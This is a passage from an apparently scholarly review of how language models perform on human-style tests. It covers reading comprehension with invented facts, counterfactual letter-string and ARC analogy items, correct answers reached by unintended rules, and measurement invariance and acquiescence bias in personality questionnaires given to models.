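Testers can learn more from a score by changing the passages, for example to texts published after the model's training data ends. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) used such texts in a study of 18 languages. Five models answered questions about 150 articles, and only the language of the article changed. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a reference answer.

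On the more demanding questions, models averaged 0.456 when the article was in English and 0.078 lower when it was in one of 16 other languages, most of which have much less text online. The difference was slightly larger for articles published after each model's cutoff date.

A model that ignored the article and answered from memory should have done equally well in every language. So the difference in scores between languages is evidence that the models were using the articles, unless an article in a language they read badly distracted them more than it helped. The difference doesn't show how much of the English score came from reading, because the models could still understand a good deal in the other languages. Cutoff dates are also only a rough guide to what a model has trained on.

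New texts often contain old facts, so a model may know many of the answers without the passage. When testing people, test writers try to avoid this by choosing obscure facts. *How efficient is translation in language testing?* describes a test with 14 short texts on subjects such as the Amazon rainforest and the need for sleep, all containing facts the students were unlikely to know. But the texts resemble encyclopedia entries, so a model may well know these facts.

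Inventing the facts is safer. If a passage describes an imaginary beetle that lives only on the bark of an imaginary tree, the model can't use its knowledge of biology to work out which tree it is. The tester should still try the questions without the passage, because the options alone may reveal the answer, as they seem to have done in HellaSwag.

A passage can also contradict what most people would assume. Suppose Mina's sister in the passage is called David. A test-taker who has read the passage will choose David, while one who relies on knowledge of names will choose one of the other three options. A wrong answer therefore shows that the test-taker relied on that knowledge, whereas the source of an ordinary wrong answer is unclear.

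Liusie and colleagues found that, on a small share of their questions, having the passage made the model less certain of its answer. The version without passages did badly on these questions. The researchers attributed this to passages that conflicted with common knowledge.

A model could understand the passage and still fail such a question because it took the question to be about the real world. This would be one of Millière and Rathkopf's auxiliary factors. Adding "according to the passage" to the question should prevent most of these misunderstandings, and using invented facts avoids them altogether.

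The best version may use two passages for the same question, as Balepur and Rudinger paired questions with the same options. In one passage Mina's sister is Emma, and in the other she is David. The tester gives credit only if the test-taker gets both right. Someone who always gives the same answer gets no credit, and someone who guesses at random among four options gets credit one time in 16. In the invented example, the tester could rewrite the passages for the 60 questions that the model answered without them. If the model's answers changed to match, it must have been using the passages.

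A model can use a passage without understanding it. *SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short text about the playwright Thomas Nabbes and the question of where the author of the play *Hannibal and Scipio* was educated. A careful reader finds the sentence that names Nabbes as the author, then the one that says he was educated at Exeter College. But only one sentence in the text contains the words "educated at", so a model could find the answer by matching those words without working out who wrote the play.

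Xiao and colleagues therefore had four models identify the sentences that supported their answers. They found that models sometimes reached correct answers through a flawed reading of the text. When a question required several sentences, all four models did much better if they had identified the right ones. This check is not conclusive, because a model might pick out the right sentences only after choosing its answer. One could also add a sentence saying that Nabbes's father was educated at a different college. Matching the words "educated at" would then lead to two colleges, and the model would have to identify which man wrote the play.

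## Experiments that alter the items: analogy

Analogy items have no passage to leave out, but researchers can rebuild them with unfamiliar material while keeping the underlying rule. The rebuilt version is called a counterfactual item. A test-taker who works out the rule should do about as well on it as on the original, while one who relies on having seen similar items should do worse.

### Matching college applicants with word counts

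Programs matched human scores on word tests long before chatbots. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) tested a program that used latent semantic analysis on 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign applicants to American colleges. One question asked which of "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated" is closest in meaning to "levied". The program scored 51.5 out of 80 (64.4%). A large sample of applicants from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6 (64.5%), which would have been high enough for admission to many universities.

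The program's only source was 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students. It counted how often each word occurred in each of about 30,000 passages and compressed the counts into 300 numbers per word. It then chose the option whose numbers were most like those of "levied". It ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". A university that admits an applicant with 64% expects them to follow lectures in English, but nobody could expect that of this program. By 2012 another program based on word statistics had answered all 80 questions correctly, according to *TOEFL Synonym Questions (State of the art)* from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

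Analogy questions seem to demand more than synonym questions, because the test-taker has to compare relations between words. Turney's *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006) used 374 analogy questions from the SAT. In one, the test-taker had to pick the pair related in the same way as mason:stone from teacher:chalk, carpenter:wood, soldier:gun, photograph:camera and book:word. The answer is carpenter:wood.

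Turney's program searched about 50 billion words of web text for short phrases that joined the two words of a pair. It counted how often each type of phrase occurred, which gave every pair a long list of numbers r, and then compared the lists by their cosine:

cos θ = (r₁ · r₂) / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

The cosine is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose there were only three types of phrase, "X cuts Y", "X and Y" and "Y in X", and the lists were (4, 1, 0) for mason:stone, (3, 2, 0) for carpenter:wood and (0, 1, 4) for book:word. The cosine with mason:stone would be 0.94 for carpenter:wood and 0.06 for book:word, so the program would choose carpenter:wood. The real program also smoothed the counts and tried synonyms of the words.

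The program scored 56%, compared with an average of about 57% for college applicants and 20% for guessing. Methods that compared only the single words, mason with carpenter and stone with wood, scored 35% at best. The phrase counts therefore did capture something about relations, but only for words that people had already written about together. If someone tells an applicant that a "dorver" is a person who carves ice, the applicant can see that dorver:ice resembles mason:stone. The program would have found no phrases containing "dorver", so it could not have answered.

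### One item on two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed analogies between strings of letters as a simple domain for studying how people make analogies. They need almost no vocabulary, and a tester can easily move them to a new alphabet. Here is an ordinary one:

a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?

The last letter moves forward one place, so the answer is i j k m.

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, used this reordered alphabet:

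xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The same item then becomes:

x y l k → x y l w
t n j r → ?

Again only the last letter changes, and in this alphabet w comes right after k. The letter after r is q, so the answer is t n j q. A test-taker who used the ordinary alphabet might answer t n j s. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so x y l k becomes x y l b and the answer is t n j a.

The six rules in these experiments are moving the last letter forward, adding the next letter, moving the first letter back, deleting a repeated letter, replacing a letter that breaks the sequence, and sorting the letters.

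### The dispute over GPT-3

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, letter-string analogy problems that used the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. It also did well on number grids, word pairs and stories, and the researchers concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3.

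Hodel and West first posted their challenge later that year. They tested 121 students at the University of Washington, who solved 18 items each, and gave GPT-3 50 items of each type. On the reordered alphabet with two-place moves, the students' accuracy stayed high, but GPT-3 got less than 10% right for four of the six rules. The exceptions were deleting and sorting, where the string already contains every letter of the answer.

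The students' results mattered because Webb had expected the new items to be much harder for people too. Hodel and West use those results only to confirm that the items were fair. They point out that adults would probably outperform children on these problems, and nobody would conclude from that that children can't reason by analogy.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison, with 263 people recruited online and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some alphabets had 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. On the simplest items, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered ones and worst on symbols.

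The pattern faded on harder items. When an item combined three complications, such as a reversed string with distracting letters in it, people answered 26.0% correctly and GPT-4 answered 19.5% correctly, regardless of the alphabet. Altering an item can't reveal much if most test-takers fail the ordinary version.

### How to interpret a drop

An altered item may simply be harder. Looking up letters in a strange alphabet takes effort, and a person might slip too. To conclude that a model relied on familiarity, a tester therefore needs to know how much more it loses than people do:

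extra drop = (model's ordinary score − its altered score) − (people's ordinary score − their altered score)

Lewis and Mitchell's other experiments provide data for three such comparisons. In one task, 301 people and the models filled in the gap in a three-by-three grid of digits that followed a rule. In another, 245 people and GPT-4 read a story and chose which of two others was the better analogy, meaning the one whose events caused one another in the same way.

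| Change to the items | People | GPT-4 | Extra drop for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: gap moved from the last position to a random one | 71.5% → 77.1% | 81.0% → 47.7% | 38.9 points |
| Grid: digits replaced by symbols | 71.5% → 70.4% | 81.0% → 79.2% | 0.7 points |
| Stories: correct story paraphrased | 78% → 70% | 86% → 72% | About 5 points |

People's scores also fell on the paraphrased stories, by more than half as much as GPT-4's. With only 18 stories, GPT-4's extra drop of 5 points could be chance. Without the human scores, the paraphrased stories would look like clear evidence against GPT-4. The original correct stories often matched the first story sentence by sentence, which probably helped both people and GPT-4.

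The grids are more informative. Unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance, so it wasn't relying on familiar digits. Moving the gap made a huge difference, although GPT-4 could say where the gap was all nine times. It therefore seems to have depended on the layout. When the gap comes last, a program trained to predict text can simply continue the pattern.

GPT-4 also showed a response bias on the stories. It chose correctly 18 times out of 18 when the right story came first, but only 13 times out of 18 when the right story came second. People chose correctly 78% of the time in either order.

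### The argument about counting

A model's score may also drop more than people's because the altered items require a separate skill that the model lacks. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) made this defence in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, arguing that reordered alphabets force a test-taker to convert letters into positions, which requires counting, and that language models count badly.

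To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Given q a h v → q a h m on the alphabet above, it used code to find that the positions changed from 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17 (counting from zero). It then moved the last letter of the next string two places forward as well. It solved 40 of 60 items with one-place moves and 30 of 60 with two-place moves. People did about as well (99 took the first kind and 97 the second). Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people.

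However, the reply changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. The version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason in writing first, and usually did. Webb and colleagues also asked again whenever GPT-4 declined to answer. The improvement could have come from the code, the written reasoning or both. The results on ten items that required adding a letter two places on do favour their explanation, because GPT-4 got only one right, and that was the only one where it used code to find the interval.

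Lewis and Mitchell reject the idea that the items require counting. They argue that a solver needs to know only that q follows r in an altered alphabet, not that r is its twelfth letter. They had also checked whether the models could name the next letter in each altered alphabet, and GPT-4 always could.

That is a good objection for one-place moves, since GPT-4 often failed to use the information it had when it had to answer at once. But the reply shows that GPT-4 could solve many of these items under better conditions, so its earlier failures were poor evidence that it couldn't reason by analogy at all. The failures are still good evidence against the original inference, because GPT-3's scores on the ordinary alphabet did not predict how it would do on another one, whereas a student's scores would have.

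Both sides also found that some wrong answers are reasonable. In one example, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the test-taker has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the alphabet used in the test, which gives j r q a h. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of the errors GPT-4 made when using code followed some valid alternative rule. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors did.

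### Current models on letter strings

Newer models have produced different results. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 600 items for each size of move, all on one reordered alphabet.

| Model | One-place items | Two-place items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
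| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% on two-place items. Four of the five models scored higher, apparently without running code, and GPT-5.4 made hardly any mistakes. It got 89.3% of the one-place items right even at its lowest effort setting.

GPT-5.4's score can't come from knowing the English alphabet, but it could come partly from having trained on these items, because the test set that Long and colleagues used had been public for some time. Counterfactual items are no longer unfamiliar once developers train a model on them. A tester can avoid this problem by making a new alphabet for every test, since 26 letters have about 4 × 10^26 possible orders. Webb and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with code, and its accuracy was nearly the same on the new alphabet.

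Some of the low scores may understate what the models can do. When the task was to replace a wrong letter in a two-place sequence, Kimi-K3 got 48% right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. In the earlier study, GPT-4 with code failed all ten items of this type, but each of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so some of the newer models' errors may also have followed valid alternative rules.

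For a model like GPT-5.4, then, a correct answer on a fresh alphabet is good evidence that it can find one of these six rules and apply it to an order it has just been given. A tester would still have to check each model separately. GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the letters moved two places instead of one, and a tester could not have predicted that from its one-place score.

The evidence on stories is older and more mixed. The review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes a test in which longer stories slightly lowered people's accuracy but lowered models' accuracy much more, particularly GPT-4's. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3 matched people on analogies that depended on the meaning of words, while GPT-4 and Llama 405B did not.

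### Right answers from the wrong rule

Letter strings allow only a few simple rules. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, has hundreds of puzzles with different rules. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Guessing is very unlikely to work because every cell must be right, but a test-taker can still produce the right grid by using an unintended rule.

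In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens. They gave three models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler collection of the same kind, and asked for the rule as well as the grid. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one and compared the results with data from people who did the same puzzles.

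OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it received the colours as numbers and could run code, while people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest numbers, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it could fail if the colours were numbered differently, and their numbering is arbitrary.

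The comparison with people is less exact than these figures suggest. The researchers could not classify the rules people gave for about 19% of their correct grids, so the human share could in principle be as high as 26%. People also saw pictures, with no numbers to sort, and Beger and colleagues accept that people might use similar shortcuts if given numbers. Even so, a model that solves the puzzle by sorting colour codes has not shown the skill ARC's designer meant to measure.

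A model may state a different rule from the one it used, as Claude did when it explained how it added numbers. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's answer grid matched its stated rule. A match can't show which rule the model used when two rules give the same grid, but the high rate makes it unlikely that most of the stated rules were unrelated to the answers.

When the models received pictures, the scores instead understated their understanding. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, because it often understood the rule but failed to draw the result correctly.

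Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "@". GPT-5.2's average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65%. The model seems to have relied on the usual digits, either because it had trained on puzzles in that format or because it did arithmetic on the colour codes. People never see the digits, so there is no human drop to compare with the model's. The symbols may also be harder for a model to process for reasons unrelated to abstract reasoning.

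People find unintended rules too, but they tend to find the same ones. On one puzzle in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), 71 people gave one of a few common wrong answers that plausibly extended the pattern, and 54 gave the correct one. A test designer who sees such results can add an example that rules out the popular mistake, but would find it much harder to anticipate a rule about the second smallest of the rarest colour codes.

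### Using the same rule in several ways

Someone who has worked out a rule can usually do more with it than solve one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the potemkin benchmark to ARC on this basis. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five examples followed it, make a new example, repair a faulty one and find an input that could produce a given output.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 public puzzles in the standard way, and two other models solved 73% and 63%. Each model's score was 25 to 52 percentage points lower when it had to pass all five new tasks on a puzzle. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time. Models also often contradicted a rule they had programmed correctly.

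Some of the gap comes from requiring success on all five tasks, since a model with an independent 90% chance on each would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. Like the original potemkin benchmark, this one has no proper human comparison. For each new puzzle, at least one of two or three team members produced the correct grid, but no group of people attempted all five tasks. The result of 8% or less is striking, but we don't know what people would have scored.

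A simpler check is to keep the task the same and ask for more grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote software that generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model they tested, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles (0.635^10). So it probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and one that worked only part of the time for many others. On a test with one grid per puzzle, a correct answer earns the same credit with either kind of rule. Here too, nobody has measured how consistent people are.

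### Rules inside the network

Since two rules can produce the same answers, some researchers have looked for the rule inside the model. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a three-step process in Llama 3 70B. Take the sequence "cat dog cat, pen cup pen, sun map", where the next word should be "sun":

1. Attention components in the early layers convert the words into abstract roles, in effect A B A, A B A, A B.
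2. Components in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles, which gives A.
3. Components in the later layers look up which word has role A in the current group and produce "sun".

The second step works on roles instead of words, so it does not depend on which words appeared together in the model's training data. Turney's program had no such step. If a model solves an item this way, it is doing roughly what a tester hopes a person does.

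But a model may have such a mechanism for one kind of rule and not for another. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) studied a closely related model, Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy on letter strings fell as the alphabet became less like the usual one. If the model had a general representation of "next", its internal states for the altered alphabets should have become gradually less similar to those for the ordinary alphabet as more letters changed position. The researchers found no such gradual change, and no sign that the model used the same representation for letter strings as for other tasks about what comes next. They caution that the tasks also differed in other ways, since only the letter-string prompts spelled out the alphabet.

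Mondorf and colleagues found more sharing in Qwen3.5-27B. They tested whether its internal states were closer together for two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for two with different operations. In the middle layers this was true 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and 71.6% of the time when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. Puzzles about the same broader concept, such as inside and outside, were less clearly grouped, at 64.5%.

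The model therefore represents the kind of change a puzzle requires, even when the details differ. Mondorf and colleagues have not established that it uses this information to produce its answers. They propose testing this directly by pushing the internal state for one puzzle towards the group for another operation and seeing whether the model then carries out that operation instead.

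## Statistical tests of measurement invariance

Outsiders can't inspect the networks inside most commercial language models because the developers don't release them. Psychologists have much the same problem with people, but they have long used tests of measurement invariance to check, from the answers alone, whether a test works the same way in two groups, such as whether a questionnaire means the same thing to men and women. Since 2023, several teams have tried to use this method to compare people with language models.

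### The definition and the ladder

The psychometrician William Meredith published the usual definition in 1993. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the trait behind them and g the group that the test-taker belongs to. The test has measurement invariance if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of the answers. Once we know how extraverted someone is, learning that they live in Boston and not San Francisco should tell us nothing more about how they will answer. Boston may still have more extraverts. The definition only rules out that two equally extraverted people have different chances of agreeing with an item because of where they live.

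To test this, researchers usually assume that each answer rises or falls with the trait in a straight line:

item response = intercept + loading × trait + error, or X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

For example, people might answer the item "I feel comfortable around people" on a scale from 1 to 5. If extraversion is measured in units above or below the average, an intercept of 3 means that people of average extraversion give an average answer of 3, and a loading of 0.8 means that people one unit above average give an average answer of 3.8. A loading near zero would mean that the item has little to do with extraversion.

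Researchers then compare the groups in steps, each stricter than the one before.

| Step | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which items belong to which trait | Only the broad structure |
| Metric invariance | The loadings as well | How strongly traits relate to one another |
| Scalar invariance | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

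An even stricter version also requires equal error variances. Comparing averages requires equal intercepts because an item can be harder to agree with in one group for reasons unrelated to the trait. A model may disagree with "I like to go to parties" because it has no body to take there. If the intercept is 3 for people and 1.5 for models, a model scores 1.5 points lower on this item than an equally extraverted person. Lin therefore requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for items with a few ordered options, before anyone compares human and model scores directly. The first two steps are not enough to support a claim that a model is more agreeable than the average person.

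Researchers fit the factor model to both groups, force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal, and check how much worse the model fits after each step. One common measure of fit, the CFI, is 1 for a perfect fit, and values of at least 0.95 usually count as acceptable. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, uses a common rule that each step may worsen the fit indices by no more than 0.01.

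*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applied the procedure to men and women simulated by a language model. The CFI was 0.954 at the first step, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. By the 0.01 rule, the scale had metric but not scalar invariance between the two groups. Both groups were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether the scale works the same way in models and people.

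Invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a shared construct. A program that copied its answers from a randomly chosen person's completed questionnaire would have no personality, but it would pass every step of invariance testing because its answers would have the same distribution as people's.

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 47 generative language models facts about 100 real Lithuanian employees, such as their age and job, and had the models answer a workplace survey as those employees. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for statistical similarity to those of 263 employees. The best model scored 0.813, while a Gaussian copula, a formula that produces random answers with roughly the right distributions and correlations, scored 0.824.

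### The missing personality factors

Most personality research uses the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When people fill in a good Big Five questionnaire, their answers to items about the same trait correlate, and the items fall into five fairly separate groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the same is true of answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

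Each language model answered a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga daily. The personas were meant to add variation, because without them the models gave the same answer to most items every time. None of the models' answers fell into the five groups. Sühr and colleagues also fitted a more detailed statistical model in which each trait has three parts (for extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness and energy). The average CFI was 0.90 for people and between 0.39 and 0.61 for the language models.

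They conclude that the questionnaire isn't invariant between people and these models because it failed at the first step. They never forced loadings or intercepts to be equal, since there is no point in comparing the details of a structure that one group lacks. The conclusion is less clear-cut under a simpler model with one factor per trait, where GPT-4's CFI was as high as 0.78 and people's was only 0.79.

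The problem did not show up in the usual reliability statistics. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items of a scale agree, averaged at least 0.90 for GPT-4, a value that testers would normally consider very good.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared questionnaire answers from 365 British adults with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. One questionnaire covered six general traits and the other covered "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. For the general traits, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately (CFI 0.75), but the items still grouped sensibly. GPT-3.5's answers produced impossible estimates, with correlations above 1, and the calculation for GPT-4 never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so the analysis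 could not be run on its answers.

Peereboom and colleagues also worked out what they would have concluded from average scores alone. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which would look alarming in a safety assessment. But its scores on dark traits correlated at about +0.41 with its scores on honesty and humility, while in people the correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57. Because the correlation is positive where it is negative in people, GPT-3.5's scores probably don't reflect either trait.

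Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population and each completed questionnaire as a member of it, which they acknowledge is a weakness. If a model is more like one person, the missing factors are unsurprising. If someone filled in the same questionnaire 400 times, their answers would vary mainly because of slips and changes of mood, and that variation need not follow the same pattern as differences between people. Peereboom and colleagues reply that the correlation between honesty and the dark traits should have kept its direction even then, but a correlation across people can disappear or reverse within one person.

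Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, avoided the problem by testing 244 different models from 49 families. They first judged whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires made sense for a language model. The original items did not meet their standard, but adapted items could. Even with the best of these questionnaires, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more.

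Models trained to follow instructions also scored higher on socially desirable traits than the versions without that training. The traits may have merged because models differ mainly in how strongly they favour the desirable answer, whatever the trait. Whatever the cause, a model's four scores carry nearly the same information, so it is a mistake to read them as four separate facts about the model.

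### Response bias and reverse-keyed items

Good questionnaires include both forward-keyed items, where agreeing raises the score, and reverse-keyed items, where agreeing lowers it. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A respondent who agrees with both may be showing a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of what the item says.

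Sühr and colleagues found such a bias in all three of their models. They flipped the scores of the reverse-keyed items, so that a high score always meant more of the trait, and compared the two kinds of item. The average difference was close to zero among about a million people, but 1.5 points on a five-point scale for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For GPT-4 it was 0.6 points, larger than the difference for 89% of people.

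Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this idea into a test of what drives the differences between models. They assume that respondent i has a trait level θ_i and a bias b_i, and that the scale has a midpoint m. Apart from random error, the respondent's average answers are then

forward-keyed items: θ_i + b_i

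reverse-keyed items: 2m − θ_i + b_i

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Now compute the covariance of the two averages across respondents. The constant 2m has no effect, and the terms that mix trait and bias cancel, which leaves

Cov(forward, reverse) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The covariance is negative when respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive when they differ more in bias. If trait and bias are independent, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variation, where ρ is the correlation between the two averages.

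The same equations separate trait and bias for a single respondent. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two averages. The bias estimate is half their sum, minus the midpoint. On a scale from 1 to 5 the midpoint is 3:

| Average on forward-keyed items | Average on reverse-keyed items | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 | (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = +1 |
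| 4 | 2 | 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 | (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0 |

Both respondents agree that they worry about things. But the first also agrees with statements about staying calm, so the first respondent's answers show a tendency to agree rather than above-average neuroticism. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give both a score of 4.

Meyer and colleagues applied the test to 56 models and 20,993 people who had answered the same 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Across the five traits, the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias therefore accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but without them the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

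The opposite signs are much stronger evidence than a poor fit index, because they don't depend on the choice of cut-off. They also help explain an odd result from Peereboom and colleagues, who found that the largest factor in both GPT models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Once researchers flip the scores of these items, a respondent who agrees with everything scores low on all of them, so the items correlate even when they belong to different traits.

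Meyer and colleagues did not run an invariance test. But if bias varies more among models than among people, a person and a model with the same trait level will have different distributions of answers, which violates Meredith's definition of invariance.

The shares describe differences between models, not the answers of any one model. If developers had trained every model to be equally agreeable, the trait would not vary, and even a tiny difference in bias would account for 100% of the variation. Some of the contrast with people may arise this way, since the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint.

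More capable models were somewhat less biased. Among open models, bias fell only slightly with size. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about the same median bias as people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average human respondent, who shows very little bias. That comparison is less fair, because in an average of thousands of people, those who tend to agree cancel out those who tend to disagree.

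Bias can also make a poor questionnaire look reliable. A respondent who agrees with everything gives perfectly consistent answers if every item is forward-keyed. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk. The more reverse-keyed items a scale had, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. For the models, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, but agreement between items fell to about zero on balanced scales.

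The 29 included choices between lotteries, where a tester can put the risky option sometimes under A and sometimes under B. Tests of ability need the same precaution. GPT-4 was more accurate on story analogies when the right story came first, so a test that always put it first would have overstated GPT-4's ability.

### The gap in cognitive tests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from personality and attitude scales, including the tests of sexism, racism and morality that Jung and colleagues gave to 17 models. These scales have no right answers, and a failure of invariance on them doesn't imply that a reading test fails too. A model's tendency to agree with every statement distorts its neuroticism score, but does little to help it answer a reading question such as where Thomas Nabbes was educated.

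Nobody seems to have published a formal invariance test that compares people and language models on reading comprehension, recall or analogy. The review *Large language model psychometrics* by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) notes that researchers have mostly discussed invariance for models used to test people, and much less for models that take the tests.

The closest thing to a test of measurement invariance is a comparison of how scores on different tasks correlate in people and in models. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and used published data on people who had done the originals. In people, scores on two working memory tasks should correlate more strongly than scores on a memory task and a test of self-control. Among 345 people who had done five of the tasks, the average correlation was 0.158 higher between tasks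 involving the same ability than between tasks involving different abilities. Among the models, it was 0.022 lower.

Digit span and n-back, the two working-memory tasks, correlated at 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. Random error is unlikely to explain the low correlation in models, because their scores were highly reliable. Digit span and the Stroop task (naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting colour word) correlated at 0.44 in models but 0.06 in people. Performance on many of the tasks rose with model size, which would make otherwise unrelated tasks correlate.

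These results suggest that a model's score on one memory task is weaker evidence of its general memory than a person's score is. They are less conclusive than an invariance test because they involve whole tasks rather than the loadings and intercepts of items. Chance could also have produced the overall difference in grouping between people and models. No people did the text versions, in which the digits and letters stay visible, so differences between the tasks could explain some of the gap.

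A proper test would give the same reading questions, in the same format, to several hundred people and as many models as possible. For questions scored right or wrong, equal loadings mean that a question separates strong from weak readers equally well in both groups, and equal intercepts mean that it is equally hard for people and models of the same ability. Until someone does this, nobody will have shown whether reading scores mean the same thing for models as for people. Researchers have begun to try the more modest alternative of checking single questions for differential functioning.

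### The call for AI-specific tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026, first posted in 2025) that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human traits in AI systems, and should develop new tests instead of repairing the human ones. They compare using human tests this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

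Their argument has two parts. The first is that testers estimated a test's loadings and intercepts from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and these values may not hold for models. For example, the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. This example again treats one model as a population, and 18 of the 60 items had to be left out because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

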